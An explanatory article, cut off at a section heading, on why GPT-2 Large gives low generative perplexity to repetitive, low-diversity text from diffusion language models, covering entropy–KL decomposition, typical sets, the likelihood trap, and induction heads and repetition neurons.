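# Why repetitive, low-diversity text scores well under a small language model, and what unigram entropy reveals

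## How does one language model grade another's text?

Generative perplexity scores text from one language model by running it through a second model and measuring how much probability the second model assigns to each word based on the words before it. Lower scores count as better. The second model is usually GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019. The measure is automatic and takes little compute, and it has become standard in research on diffusion language models, which write a text by refining many positions at once over several steps. However, text that repeats itself or uses few different words is easy to predict, so a model that writes badly can score better than human writing. Researchers therefore often also report unigram entropy, which measures how varied the words within a text are.

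### Predicting a text token by token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens; "the" is a single token, while a rare surname may take three or four. An autoregressive model works from left to right and gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. After "The cat sat on the", for example, "mat" might get 0.3 and "treaty" 0.00001. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these conditional probabilities:

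p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A product of a thousand small probabilities is awkward to handle, so researchers use its negative logarithm, called the negative log-likelihood. A token with probability 1 contributes 0, a token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69, and a token with probability 0.01 contributes 4.61. The text's total is the sum of these values. They are measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

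Perplexity turns the average cost per token back into an ordinary number. Take the sentence "The dog barked loudly", with made-up probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| dog | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| barked | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| loudly | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The total is 6.91 nats, the average is 1.73, and the perplexity is e^1.73, or about 5.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over 5.6 tokens at every position would get the same score. One improbable token can raise the perplexity a lot. If the last token had a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.20, the perplexity would be 37.6.

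The same arithmetic applies to a whole source of text. The entropy of a source is the average cost of its outputs under its own probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats per toss, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Cross-entropy is the average cost when the outputs come from one distribution and the probabilities from another. If a model gives heads 0.9 and tails 0.1, tosses of a fair coin cost it 1.20 nats on average. The excess over the coin's own entropy, here 0.51 nats, is the KL divergence from the coin to the model, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Direction matters. With the roles exchanged, so that the tosses come from the 90/10 coin and the model assumes a fair one, the excess is 0.37 nats. In general:

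cross-entropy = entropy of the source + KL divergence from the source to the model

### Ordinary and generative perplexity

Researchers ordinarily use perplexity to test a model on human text it has not seen in training. Radford and colleagues did this with GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their version with 762 million parameters scored 22.05, and their largest, with 1,542 million, scored 17.48. They tested both models on the same text, so its entropy added the same amount to the average log loss behind each score. The larger model scored lower because its predictions were closer to human writing.

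Generative perplexity uses the same formula as ordinary perplexity, but with different inputs. *Beyond Masks* (2026) defines it using text from the model under evaluation and likelihoods from an off-the-shelf model. The model under evaluation, together with its sampling settings, is the generator. The off-the-shelf model is the grader, and it stays frozen, meaning it gets no further training.

| | Ordinary perplexity | Generative perplexity |
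|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Human writers | The generator under test |
| Source of the probabilities | The model under test | A frozen grader |
| Meaning of a lower score | The model under test predicts human text better | The grader predicts the generator's text better |

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, set out the change in two steps. Let P stand for the distribution of human text, G for the generator and R for the grader. The quantity one would like to know is the average of −log G(x) over human texts x. Exchanging data and model turns it into the average of −log P(x) over the generator's texts. But no one can compute P, the probability of a text in human language at large, so R takes its place:

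average of −log G(x) over texts from P → average of −log P(x) over texts from G → average of −log R(x) over texts from G

When each generator is scored on its own text instead of a shared one, the entropy of the text is no longer the same for all generators. And because a separate model does the grading, any peculiarity of the grader affects the score.

*Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) runs each 1,024-token text through GPT-2 Large in one forward pass. This gives 1,023 negative log-probabilities, because the first token has no preceding text to predict it from. The paper averages these values and exponentiates the result to get the text's perplexity, then reports the mean perplexity over many texts. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, a benchmark for diffusion language models, instead sum the negative log-probabilities across all texts, divide by the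 total number of tokens and exponentiate once. For two equally long texts with perplexities of 10 and 40, the first method gives 25 and the second gives 20.

### Why diffusion models need an outside grader

An autoregressive model can compute the probability of any text directly from the product above, so comparing likelihoods requires no grader. A diffusion language model starts from a fully corrupted sequence, such as one made entirely of mask symbols, and replaces the corruption with text step by step. Many routes lead to the same finished text. If a model reveals a four-token sentence one token at a time, it can do so in 24 orders; for a ten-token sentence there are more than 3.6 million. The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all these routes. Franca and Tong point out that each step takes little compute to evaluate, but the number of routes grows exponentially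 with the length of the text and the number of steps. Some diffusion models work on continuous vectors and convert them to tokens at the end, so the sum becomes an integral over every vector that would decode to the text, which is no easier to compute.

Researchers can compute only a bound. Lou, Meng and Ermon (2023), in *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution*, proved an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of their model SEDD and used it for both training and evaluation. Such a bound equals the true negative log-likelihood plus some slack. For models with a continuous hidden state, Jiang and colleagues identify the slack as the KL divergence between the distribution of hidden states that the evaluator assumes for a given text and the distribution that the model implies. The implied distribution can't be computed, so the size of the slack is unknown.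 A slack of s nats per token makes the reported perplexity e^s times the true value.

Unknown slack can reverse a ranking when it differs between models. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, argue that it does differ, because models with different hidden variables have different gaps. The design of the bound also varies. Zekri, Uscidda and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots*, build theirs from single noisy snapshots of a text instead of the whole noising path. Suppose the reported bounds are 3.40 nats per token for model A and 3.50 for model B. If A's slack is 0.05 and B's is 0.25, the true values are 3.35 and 3.25, and B is the better model. Jiang and colleagues prove that the same pair of reported bounds is consistent with either order of the true likelihoods. They present this as a point of logic and do not claim that any published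 ranking is reversed.

Measurements on LangFlow, a continuous diffusion model, show how much the likelihood bound can depend on the evaluator's choices. With the default setting, the bound corresponded to a perplexity of 34.7. Narrowing the assumed noise by one percent raised this to 37.4, with no change to the model. Even a loose bound can still show that a diffusion model has a better likelihood than an autoregressive model, provided the upper bound on its negative log-likelihood is below the autoregressive model's exact value on the same text.

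Pynadath and colleagues add a reason to examine samples even where likelihoods are comparable. Much of this research uses models with around 150 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and these models typically aren't fine-tuned further. The generated text is therefore what matters, and a model's likelihood can be a poor guide to it. Generative perplexity requires only samples from the generator and a grader that can score them, so it applies to every kind of model.

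### Why GPT-2 Large and OpenWebText

Researchers used language models to grade text before GPT-2 Large became the usual grader. *Continuous diffusion for categorical data* (2022), an early study of diffusion for text, used an autoregressive model with 1.3 billion parameters and already reported unigram entropy alongside the model's score. The researchers found that the score agreed well with their own impression of quality "as long as the entropy remains high enough". *The Diffusion Duality, Chapter II* (February 2026) describes grading by GPT-2 Large as standard practice.

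The reason lies mostly in the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, the site's measure of approval. After cleaning, the collection held about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI published neither the collection nor the code behind it. This led Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then students at Brown University, to build an open imitation, OpenWebText. It caught on slowly, but by early 2023 it was the most downloaded of some 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Monthly downloads peaked at about 1.2 million that February.

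OpenWebText has roughly 9 billion tokens, which Pynadath and colleagues say is near the limit of what researchers can train on with an academic budget. Researchers therefore train small diffusion models on it, and GPT-2 is a natural grader for them because it was trained on nearly the same kind of text. The main alternative, LM1B, consists of news sentences in shuffled order, so it can't be used to test whether a model can keep a passage coherent.

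GPT-2 Large has 762 million parameters and 36 layers. It can process up to 1,024 tokens at a time, which is also the usual length of the generated texts. It is very small by 2026 standards, but researchers still use it because most earlier results were scored with it, and scores from different graders are not comparable.

### What human text scores

A generative perplexity means little without the same grader's ordinary perplexity on human text. Franca and Tong report 17.1 for OpenWebText in the October 2026 revision of their paper. Jiang and colleagues report 15.14 for a sample of 512 texts, and 14.91 and 15.11 for two other samples. Both teams used GPT-2 Large and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, so the two-point difference probably comes from which passages they drew and how they prepared and averaged them.

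Text length matters much more. When Jiang and colleagues cut the texts to 128 tokens, the human reference rose to 25.96, because the average token in a short text has less context before it. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), human texts of 512 tokens score 25.4 under the grader, a pretrained GPT-2. Franca and Tong report 56.9 for LM1B, which has shuffled sentences and 128-token texts. A generator that scores 25 might therefore look mediocre or excellent, depending on which human figure it is compared with.

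Franca and Tong used a human reference score of 17.1 and measured 20.7 for Plaid, a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, 35.3 for a small autoregressive model, and 110.5 for MDLM, a widely used masked diffusion model. Lower scores are better, and these seem to show how close each model comes to human writing. Scores below the human reference can't be reliably interpreted this way.

Jiang and colleagues took 512 different passages from OpenWebText and made each into a text of 1,024 tokens by starting the passage again after 511 tokens. One of these texts opens with a few lines about the musician Prince and returns to them halfway through. Every sentence is human-written, but no reader would think the repetition improved the text. Under GPT-2 Large, the unaltered sample had a perplexity of 15.14, and the repeated passages had a perplexity of 4.63.

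## Why does the arithmetic of the score reward lost diversity?

Generative perplexity rises with both the variety of the generator's output and how far that output departs from the grader's distribution. A generator can therefore lower its score by writing less varied text, even if the text is no closer to the grader's distribution or to human writing.

### Splitting the score in two

As before, G stands for the generator and R for the grader. For any text x of n tokens that G can write,

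−log R(x) = −log G(x) + log [G(x) / R(x)]

The log G(x) terms on the right cancel, so the equation holds for every such text. Averaging over the generator's texts turns the left side into the cross-entropy. On the right, the average of −log G(x) is the joint entropy H(G), which is high when the generator writes many different texts and zero when it always writes the same one. The average of log [G(x) / R(x)] is the KL divergence from G to R. Dividing by n gives values per token:

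log(generative perplexity) = H(G)/n + KL(G‖R)/n

This is exact when researchers average the costs over all tokens and exponentiate once. For ordinary perplexity, with human text P and a model M under test, the same steps give

log(ordinary perplexity) = H(P)/n + KL(P‖M)/n

In ordinary perplexity, the data entropy H(P) is the same for every model, so scores differ only through the KL divergence. In generative perplexity, the entropy is the generator's own, so it can differ between models. Franca and Tong point out that a lower score can then come from a closer match to the grader or from a loss of diversity, and the score alone can't show which because it is only the sum of the two terms.

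In the repeated OpenWebText passages, for example, a source that writes a 511-token human passage twice has only a little over half the joint entropy per token of a source that writes 1,024 fresh tokens, because the first half of the text determines the second. The measured cross-entropy under GPT-2 Large fell by a similar proportion, from 2.72 to 1.53 nats per token, but only because GPT-2 Large predicts repeats well. Under a model that couldn't use the repetition to predict tokens, the KL divergence would have risen by as much as the entropy fell, and the score would have barely moved.

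### The best score goes to a generator with one text

Let x* be the text to which the grader assigns the highest probability. No text has a lower loss than x*, so a generator that always writes x* has the lowest possible average loss. Franca and Tong prove that any generator that sometimes writes a text with lower probability under the grader has a higher average loss.

A perfect copy of the grader has a KL divergence of zero from it, so its cross-entropy under the grader equals the grader's own entropy. That entropy is an average of negative log-probabilities over likely and unlikely texts, so it exceeds the negative log-probability of x*, the most likely text, unless all texts are equally likely. The proof also works if researchers compute a perplexity for each text and average the results.

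Take a toy grader with three possible texts, each one token long. It gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2.

| Generator | Joint entropy | KL divergence | Total cost in nats | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the grader exactly | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 | 2.80 |
| Writes A and B equally often, never C | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 2.58 |
| Always writes A | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
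| Always writes C | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 5.00 |

The perfect copy scores worse than the generator that has lost C, which scores worse than the one that can write only A. Franca and Tong show that if a generator writes the most likely text with probability α and otherwise copies the grader, its score improves linearly as α rises from 0 (a perfect copy) to 1 (complete collapse).

Losing diversity lowers generative perplexity only when the remaining texts are, on average, more predictable to the grader than the texts that disappeared. In the last row of the table, always writing C also brings the joint entropy to zero, but it gives the worst score of the four.

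With GPT-2's vocabulary, the number of possible 1,024-token texts has more than 4,800 digits, so nobody can search them all for x*. The proof shows that researchers who use the score to choose between models or sampling settings will tend to favor less diverse text. It doesn't show that any published model has collapsed.

### Why missing kinds of text cost almost nothing

The KL divergence doesn't reliably protect against this, even though it is zero only for a perfect copy, because it is an average over the generator's own texts. A text that the generator never writes doesn't enter the average, however common it is under the grader.

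Suppose half of the grader's probability lies on news articles and half on recipes, and a generator copies the news half perfectly but never writes a recipe. Every article is then twice as likely under the generator as under the grader, so the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats per text. Over 1,024 tokens, that is 0.0007 nats per token, which raises the perplexity by less than a tenth of a percent. A generator that kept only a tenth of the grader's probability, in the right proportions, would have a KL divergence of 2.30 nats per text, or 0.002 per token.

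Even this small penalty may not affect the score. If news and recipes are equally hard to predict, dropping recipes lowers the joint entropy by 0.69 nats and raises the KL divergence by the same amount, so generative perplexity stays the same. If news is easier to predict, the score improves. For example, if the grader's average loss is 2.5 nats per token on news and 3.1 on recipes, a perfect copy of the grader averages 2.8 and has a perplexity of 16.4, while the news-only generator has a perplexity of 12.2.

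Ordinary perplexity averages over human texts, so its KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from that of generative perplexity. A model that gave recipes zero probability would have infinite perplexity if the test set contained even one recipe. Researchers call this direction mean-seeking because a model must spread its probability over everything in the data to do well. The direction in generative perplexity is mode-seeking because a generator can do well by producing texts to which the grader assigns high probability, without covering all such texts.

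### How large the effect is

Perplexity is an exponential, so a fixed change in entropy changes it by a fixed percentage. If the KL divergence stays the same, a fall of 0.3 nats per token in joint entropy multiplies generative perplexity by e^−0.3, or 0.74, a cut of 26%. A score of 35 becomes 26, and a score of 110 becomes 81. A fall of 0.1 nats cuts the score by 10%, and a fall of 1 nat cuts it by 63%. The news-only generator is an example, since its entropy is 0.3 nats per token lower than the copy's and its KL divergence is hardly any higher.

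Pynadath and colleagues give the same rule without dividing by text length, and use it to explain why small shifts in entropy can reverse the ranking of two models. The division affects the size of the effect. If the KL divergence stays fixed, a drop in entropy of 0.3 nats per token (about 307 nats over a 1,024-token text) lowers perplexity by 26%, while a drop of 0.3 nats over the whole text lowers it by 0.03%. In practice, changing the sampling settings usually changes the KL divergence too, so the 26% doesn't predict the effect of a given setting.

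Franca and Tong give two reasons why measuring the joint entropy and subtracting it doesn't fix the score. The first is that the entropy can't be estimated from the samples available. In a bank of 1,024 generated texts, nearly every text is unique, so the simplest estimator assigns each a probability of 1/1,024. It returns log 1,024, or 6.9 nats per text, whether the generator can write thousands of texts or billions. For comparison, the negative log-likelihood of a 1,024-token human text under GPT-2 Large is roughly 2,900 nats. Better estimators need strong assumptions about the structure of the text, for example that each token depends only on a few tokens before it.

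The other reason would remain even with a perfect entropy estimate and a grader that matched human language exactly. Subtracting the entropy from the cross-entropy would then give the KL divergence from the generator to human text. In this direction, the divergence hardly penalises a generator for omitting kinds of text that people write.

### A biased coin and typical sets

A source's most likely output can be a bad example of what it usually produces. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a sequence of 100 tosses is scored by its negative log probability under the coin's true probabilities, so lower is better. Each head adds 0.105 nats and each tail adds 2.303. The most likely sequence is all heads, which scores 0.105 nats per toss. The coin's real output averages 0.325 nats per toss, which is the coin's entropy.

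| Tails in 100 tosses | Cost in nats per toss | Probability of one particular sequence | Number of such sequences | Probability of this many tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.215 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 75 million | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.325 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 17 trillion | 13.2% |
| 15 | 0.435 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 250 quadrillion | 3.3% |

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and is tossed 100 times. All heads is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with ten tails. But only one sequence is all heads, and about 17 trillion have ten tails, so all heads would come up only about once in 38,000 attempts. A grader that scores sequences using the coin's true probabilities would still give a fake coin that always landed heads a perplexity of 1.11, against 1.38 for the real one, where lower is better.

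About 94% of attempts give between 5 and 15 tails. These sequences make up roughly one in four trillion of all possible sequences of 100 tosses. Such a group is called a typical set, which *Typicality, entropy and the generalization of statistical mechanics* (2024) describes as a small fraction of the possible states with a total probability close to one. Within the set, the negative log-probability per toss is close to the entropy, and it gets closer as sequences grow. Its standard deviation is 0.066 nats for 100 tosses and 0.0066 nats for 10,000. The all-heads sequence lies outside the typical set because its negative log-probability per toss is too low.

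*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) applies the idea to language models, with theoretical and experimental support for a law that the perplexity of any long text generated by a model must obey. According to the paper, it is still an open question how much the typical sets of different models overlap. This matters for generative perplexity because one model generates the text and a different one scores it.

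The coin example shows why a score far below the human reference is a warning sign. If human texts of a given length average about 2.7 nats per token under GPT-2 Large, a collection that averages 1.5 is unlike human text, just as one that averages 4 is. A normal score doesn't prove quality, though. Ninety heads followed by ten tails averages exactly 0.325 nats per toss, the expected score for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, but the sequence clearly doesn't look like a series of random tosses.

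### The same effect in images

This problem appeared in image models before it became prominent in work on diffusion language models. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model's likelihoods could identify images unlike its training data. The researchers trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the negative log-likelihood of several kinds of image in bits per dimension, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel. As with perplexity, a lower number means a higher likelihood.

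| Images scored by Glow after training on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 2.39 |
| A uniform grey image | 0.59 |
| Random pixels | 15.77 |

A model trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs. A uniform grey image received the highest likelihood of all, and shifting real photographs toward grey also raised their likelihood. The gap between photographs and house numbers was present throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers.

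Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explained these results with the same split as above. The average negative log-likelihood of a set of images is the entropy of that set plus its KL divergence from the model. House numbers are simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles and presumably have less entropy, so they can get higher likelihoods on average even under a perfect model of the photographs. A constant image has no variety. This also explains why there is no reverse effect, since the more complex set always has the larger entropy term.

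This explanation may be incomplete. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem didn't measure how much each term contributes, because entropy is hard to estimate for images too. They also discuss an objection from other researchers, who blame badly fitted models. If house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have no images in common, a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers a probability of zero. Real models don't, so poor fit is probably part of the cause.

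Checking only whether a likelihood is typical can also fail. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that a set of images can have lower entropy than the training data and a larger KL divergence, and that these differences can offset each other, making the average log-likelihood look normal. They view more favourably methods that also score each image under a second, more general model and take the difference. The entropy of the images appears in both averages and cancels, leaving only the difference between two KL divergences.

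Image diffusion models behave the same way. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that steers toward images of high likelihood. Depending on the noise level at which the steering began, it produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10 they compared its output with 512 ordinary samples at each noise level, and no ordinary sample had a higher likelihood. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images with seven levels of blur, they found a 97% correlation between likelihood and compressed file size, which measures the information in an image, with smaller files having higher likelihoods. The ordinary sampler never returned such images in practice, just as people who toss the biased coin almost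 never see 100 heads.

### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, compared the likelihood of text with human judgements of its quality, across the whole range of likelihoods. Earlier researchers had noticed that language models' most likely outputs tend to be poor, especially in machine translation and open-ended writing. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) both to write the texts and to compute their likelihoods. The model continued the first 20 words of a news article with exactly 30 tokens.

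Zhang and colleagues chose 100 continuations that covered a wide range of likelihoods and had 146 crowdworkers rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". They averaged the ratings in groups of five continuations with similar likelihoods. The average ratings rose with likelihood up to a log-probability of −58.09 for the whole continuation, and then fell. They called this the likelihood trap. For a 30-token continuation, the turning point is 1.94 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 6.9.

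In their examples, repetitive text scored higher than sensible text, and nonsense scored lower. For the opening of an article about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a sensible continuation about the players had a log-probability of −74. A continuation that finished the sentence and then started the article again had a log-probability of −14, a perplexity of about 1.6. For another prompt, about a telephone menu, a string of broken names and letters had −229, a reasonable sentence −86, and a repetition of the prompt −23.

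Fewer than 0.5% of the model's ordinary samples were likelier than the turning point. A generator that samples from GPT-2 without adjustment therefore rarely passes that point, but one that searches for likely text easily can. The exact threshold doesn't carry over to other settings, because it comes from short continuations and varied between prompts. For some prompts, nearly half of the ordinary samples lay above it. The ratings were also noisy. Only 136 of 550 candidate raters passed the qualification test in the paper's appendix, and even qualified raters often disagreed. When five people judged the same pairs of texts, their agreement was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

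Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, though they mention an earlier proposal that poor examples in the training data are responsible. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*, later offered an explanation close to the idea of typical sets. They proposed that human-like language should carry a certain amount of information, so a text can be too predictable as well as too surprising.

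Likelihood wasn't a good guide to quality below the turning point either. Zhang and colleagues built a sampler that favoured likely continuations but discarded any above −58.09, and raters liked its output less than that of any other adjusted sampling method in the study. In another test, they paired texts that GPT-2 gave the same total probability, one sampled from the model without adjustment and the other at a temperature of 0.7, which concentrates each choice on the likelier tokens. Raters clearly preferred the texts sampled at 0.7.

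## Why does an autoregressive model find repeated text so easy to predict?

The texts that researchers find with the lowest, and therefore best, scores under GPT-2 Large are often loops that repeat one phrase or sentence. When a passage recurs, the model assigns a much higher probability to the token that followed it last time, and further repetitions usually raise that probability again.

### Each repetition makes the next one likelier

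In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) fed GPT-2 Large the same phrase many times in a row and found that the phrase's probability rose with each repetition, which they called a positive feedback loop. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, whether long or short, and even for phrases made of randomly chosen tokens.

They also had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, using different rules for choosing the next token. They scored the results with the same model and counted a text as stuck if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

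| How the next token was chosen | Perplexity | Texts stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest token (greedy decoding) | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, which keeps the 16 likeliest partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Unadjusted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% |

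The human figure isn't comparable with the 15 to 17 for OpenWebText, because the texts here are shorter and continue a given opening. Within the table, every method that scored below 4 looped far more often than people do. Beam search looped less than greedy decoding partly because wide beams tend to produce shorter texts, which have less room for three repeats. In one example, beam search continued a story about unicorns in the Andes by repeating "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" over and over.

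Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in more detail in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model, about the size of GPT-2 Large, on WikiText-103. They then gave it texts of one sentence repeated 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They used 1,000 sentences from WikiText-103, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

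In all three collections, when text had appeared once before, more than 90% of its tokens were more likely than they had been the first time. With further copies, the average probability and the share of tokens that were the model's first choice both kept rising, then levelled off. As that share rises, greedy decoding becomes less likely to leave the loop. Xu and colleagues called this the self-reinforcement effect.

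The effect was stronger for sentences that were already likely before they were repeated. Xu and colleagues divided the WikiText-103 sentences into five groups by their initial average token probability, and the groups that started higher also ended higher. The probability of sentences from books and Wikipedia rose faster than that of random strings and reached a higher maximum. Greedy decoding and beam search are therefore especially prone to loops, because they tend to produce likely sentences.

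More recent models behave the same way. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) repeated sentences ten times in the input of a Llama model whose width they had cut by a quarter. The probability of the token that continued the loop rose quickly and then levelled off. They separate the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. The chance of staying has more influence on long loops because it applies at every token. If it is 0.9 per token, a loop has about a 0.003% chance of lasting 100 more tokens, compared with 37% if it is 0.99.

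In plain sampling, the chance that a model continues a loop with a particular token is the probability it assigns to that token. The token's score is the negative log of the same probability, so a token with probability 0.99 adds only about 0.01 nats to the loss. A loop that the model rarely leaves when generating text therefore also has a very low loss when the model scores it.

Whether a model enters a loop can depend on just two tokens. In texts from the unpruned Llama model, Lee and colleagues found where each loop began and replaced only the first two tokens with alternatives from the model's top two candidates. This reduced the share of texts dominated by repetition from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding, and from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling.

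Models assign high probability to loops even though people rarely write them. Xu and colleagues report that only about 0.02% of sentences in WikiText-103 directly repeat the sentence before. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text seldom stays highly predictable for several tokens in a row. The model must have learned to predict repeats from something other than examples of sentence loops.

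### Induction heads

Repeated text is easy to predict partly because language models learn a general copying mechanism in training. GPT-2 and most other language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers, each with several attention heads. At every position, a head gives a weight to each earlier position and passes on information from those with high weights.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that complete a pattern the text has already shown. If token A came before token B earlier on, and A now appears again, these induction heads make B more likely. In a text that begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the mechanism works as follows:

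1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" preceded it.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, compares the current token, the second "cat", with these records. The record at "sat" matches, so this position gets a high weight.
3. The induction head raises the score of the token at that position, and "sat" becomes a more likely next token.

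Once the text continues with "sat", the same steps point to "on", and the process repeats until the end of the passage. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. Before the first layer acts, the position of "sat" and the second "cat" share no information, so the later head would have nothing to match.

The mechanism doesn't depend on what A and B are. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must give high weight to the token that followed last time and raise that token's score. A model with such heads can therefore copy passages unlike anything in its training data, which fits the finding that even random phrases become more likely when they are repeated. Olsson and colleagues also found that these heads can complete patterns in which the earlier tokens are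 only similar to the current ones, so text that repeats itself with small changes may also be easy to predict.

Copying is useful to a model because human text repeats names, technical terms and set phrases. Once an article has mentioned "Manganiello", its first syllable is a strong clue to the rest when the name comes up again. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads form early, in a short period when the models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. This happened in models of every size they studied, except those with only one layer. GPT-2 Large has more than one layer.

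The evidence that induction heads cause this improvement is strongest for small models. When Olsson and colleagues switched off the heads in small models, most of the benefit from earlier text disappeared, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the causal tests to somewhat larger models, which learned to predict artificial token sequences from earlier tokens in the same sequence. With their induction heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion parameters did only slightly better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

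### Repetition neurons

Besides attention heads, transformers contain neurons, simple units that process each position between the attention steps. Some neurons become more active when a text starts to repeat itself. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, looked for these repetition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Over 1,000 texts, they compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before a loop started with its average in the 30 tokens after, and ranked the neurons by the increase. Most of the top 1,000 were in the later layers.

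To see what these parts do, the researchers gave the model ten labelled examples of letter or word sequences and asked it to label another. Some sequences followed a pattern, such as XHXH, and others didn't, such as ZEWF. The researchers then switched off some of the model's parts and measured how many patterned sequences it still recognised.

| Parts of Llama-3.1-8B switched off | Drop in patterned sequences recognised, in percentage points |
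|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in middle layers | 2 to 7 |
| 250 repetition neurons in late layers | 38 to 68 |
| The top 3% of induction heads | 53 to 77 |
| Late repetition neurons and induction heads together | Over 90 in three of five tasks |

Switching off random neurons and heads had almost no effect. Doan and colleagues conclude that induction heads detect a repeated structure and then activate neurons that enforce the repeat. The experiment supports a role for both but is weaker evidence for their order. If they worked strictly in sequence, switching off either would stop the process, and switching off the other as well would add nothing. Switching off both caused a larger drop, which suggests that each also contributes independently.

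The same neurons and heads also affect what the model writes. In 100 greedily generated texts with loops, switching off the late repetition neurons at the point where the loop began cut repetition by up to 40%. Switching off the top induction heads also reduced it sharply, but switching off random heads had some effect too, and removing more induction heads brought some of the repetition back. Switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers made loops less common but barely affected the recognition of patterns, so writing a loop and recognising a pattern rely partly on different neurons.

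The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one group of researchers found directions in a model's internal activity that specifically represent repetition, and that another proposed that loops arise when induction heads dominate the output so strongly that other heads contribute little to it.

Copying from context doesn't account for every loop, however. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two ways of getting the same loop from Pythia, a family of openly available models. First they gave the 1.4-billion-parameter model the openings of 16,000 human sentences and let it continue greedily, and 82% of the continuations fell into a loop. Then they removed the human text before each looping passage and presented the passage twice so that the model would copy it.

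The model's probabilities rose with each cycle in both settings. After human text, they were already high in the first cycle. When the model had only the bare passage, they started low and jumped after the second cycle. Two attention heads were active in both settings, though after human text they reached full strength only after two cycles. Other heads were active in only one setting. Mahaut and Franzon infer that a loop can begin for reasons other than copying, and that copying takes over once there is text to copy.

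A grader that scores another model's output is probably closer to the second setting, since it didn't generate the passage. The first occurrence is then about as hard to predict as any other text of its kind, and prediction gets easier starting with the first repeat.

### Training data or the network?

Researchers disagree about why models repeat text. Some attribute it to repetition in the training text, and others to induction heads and repetition neurons in the trained network.

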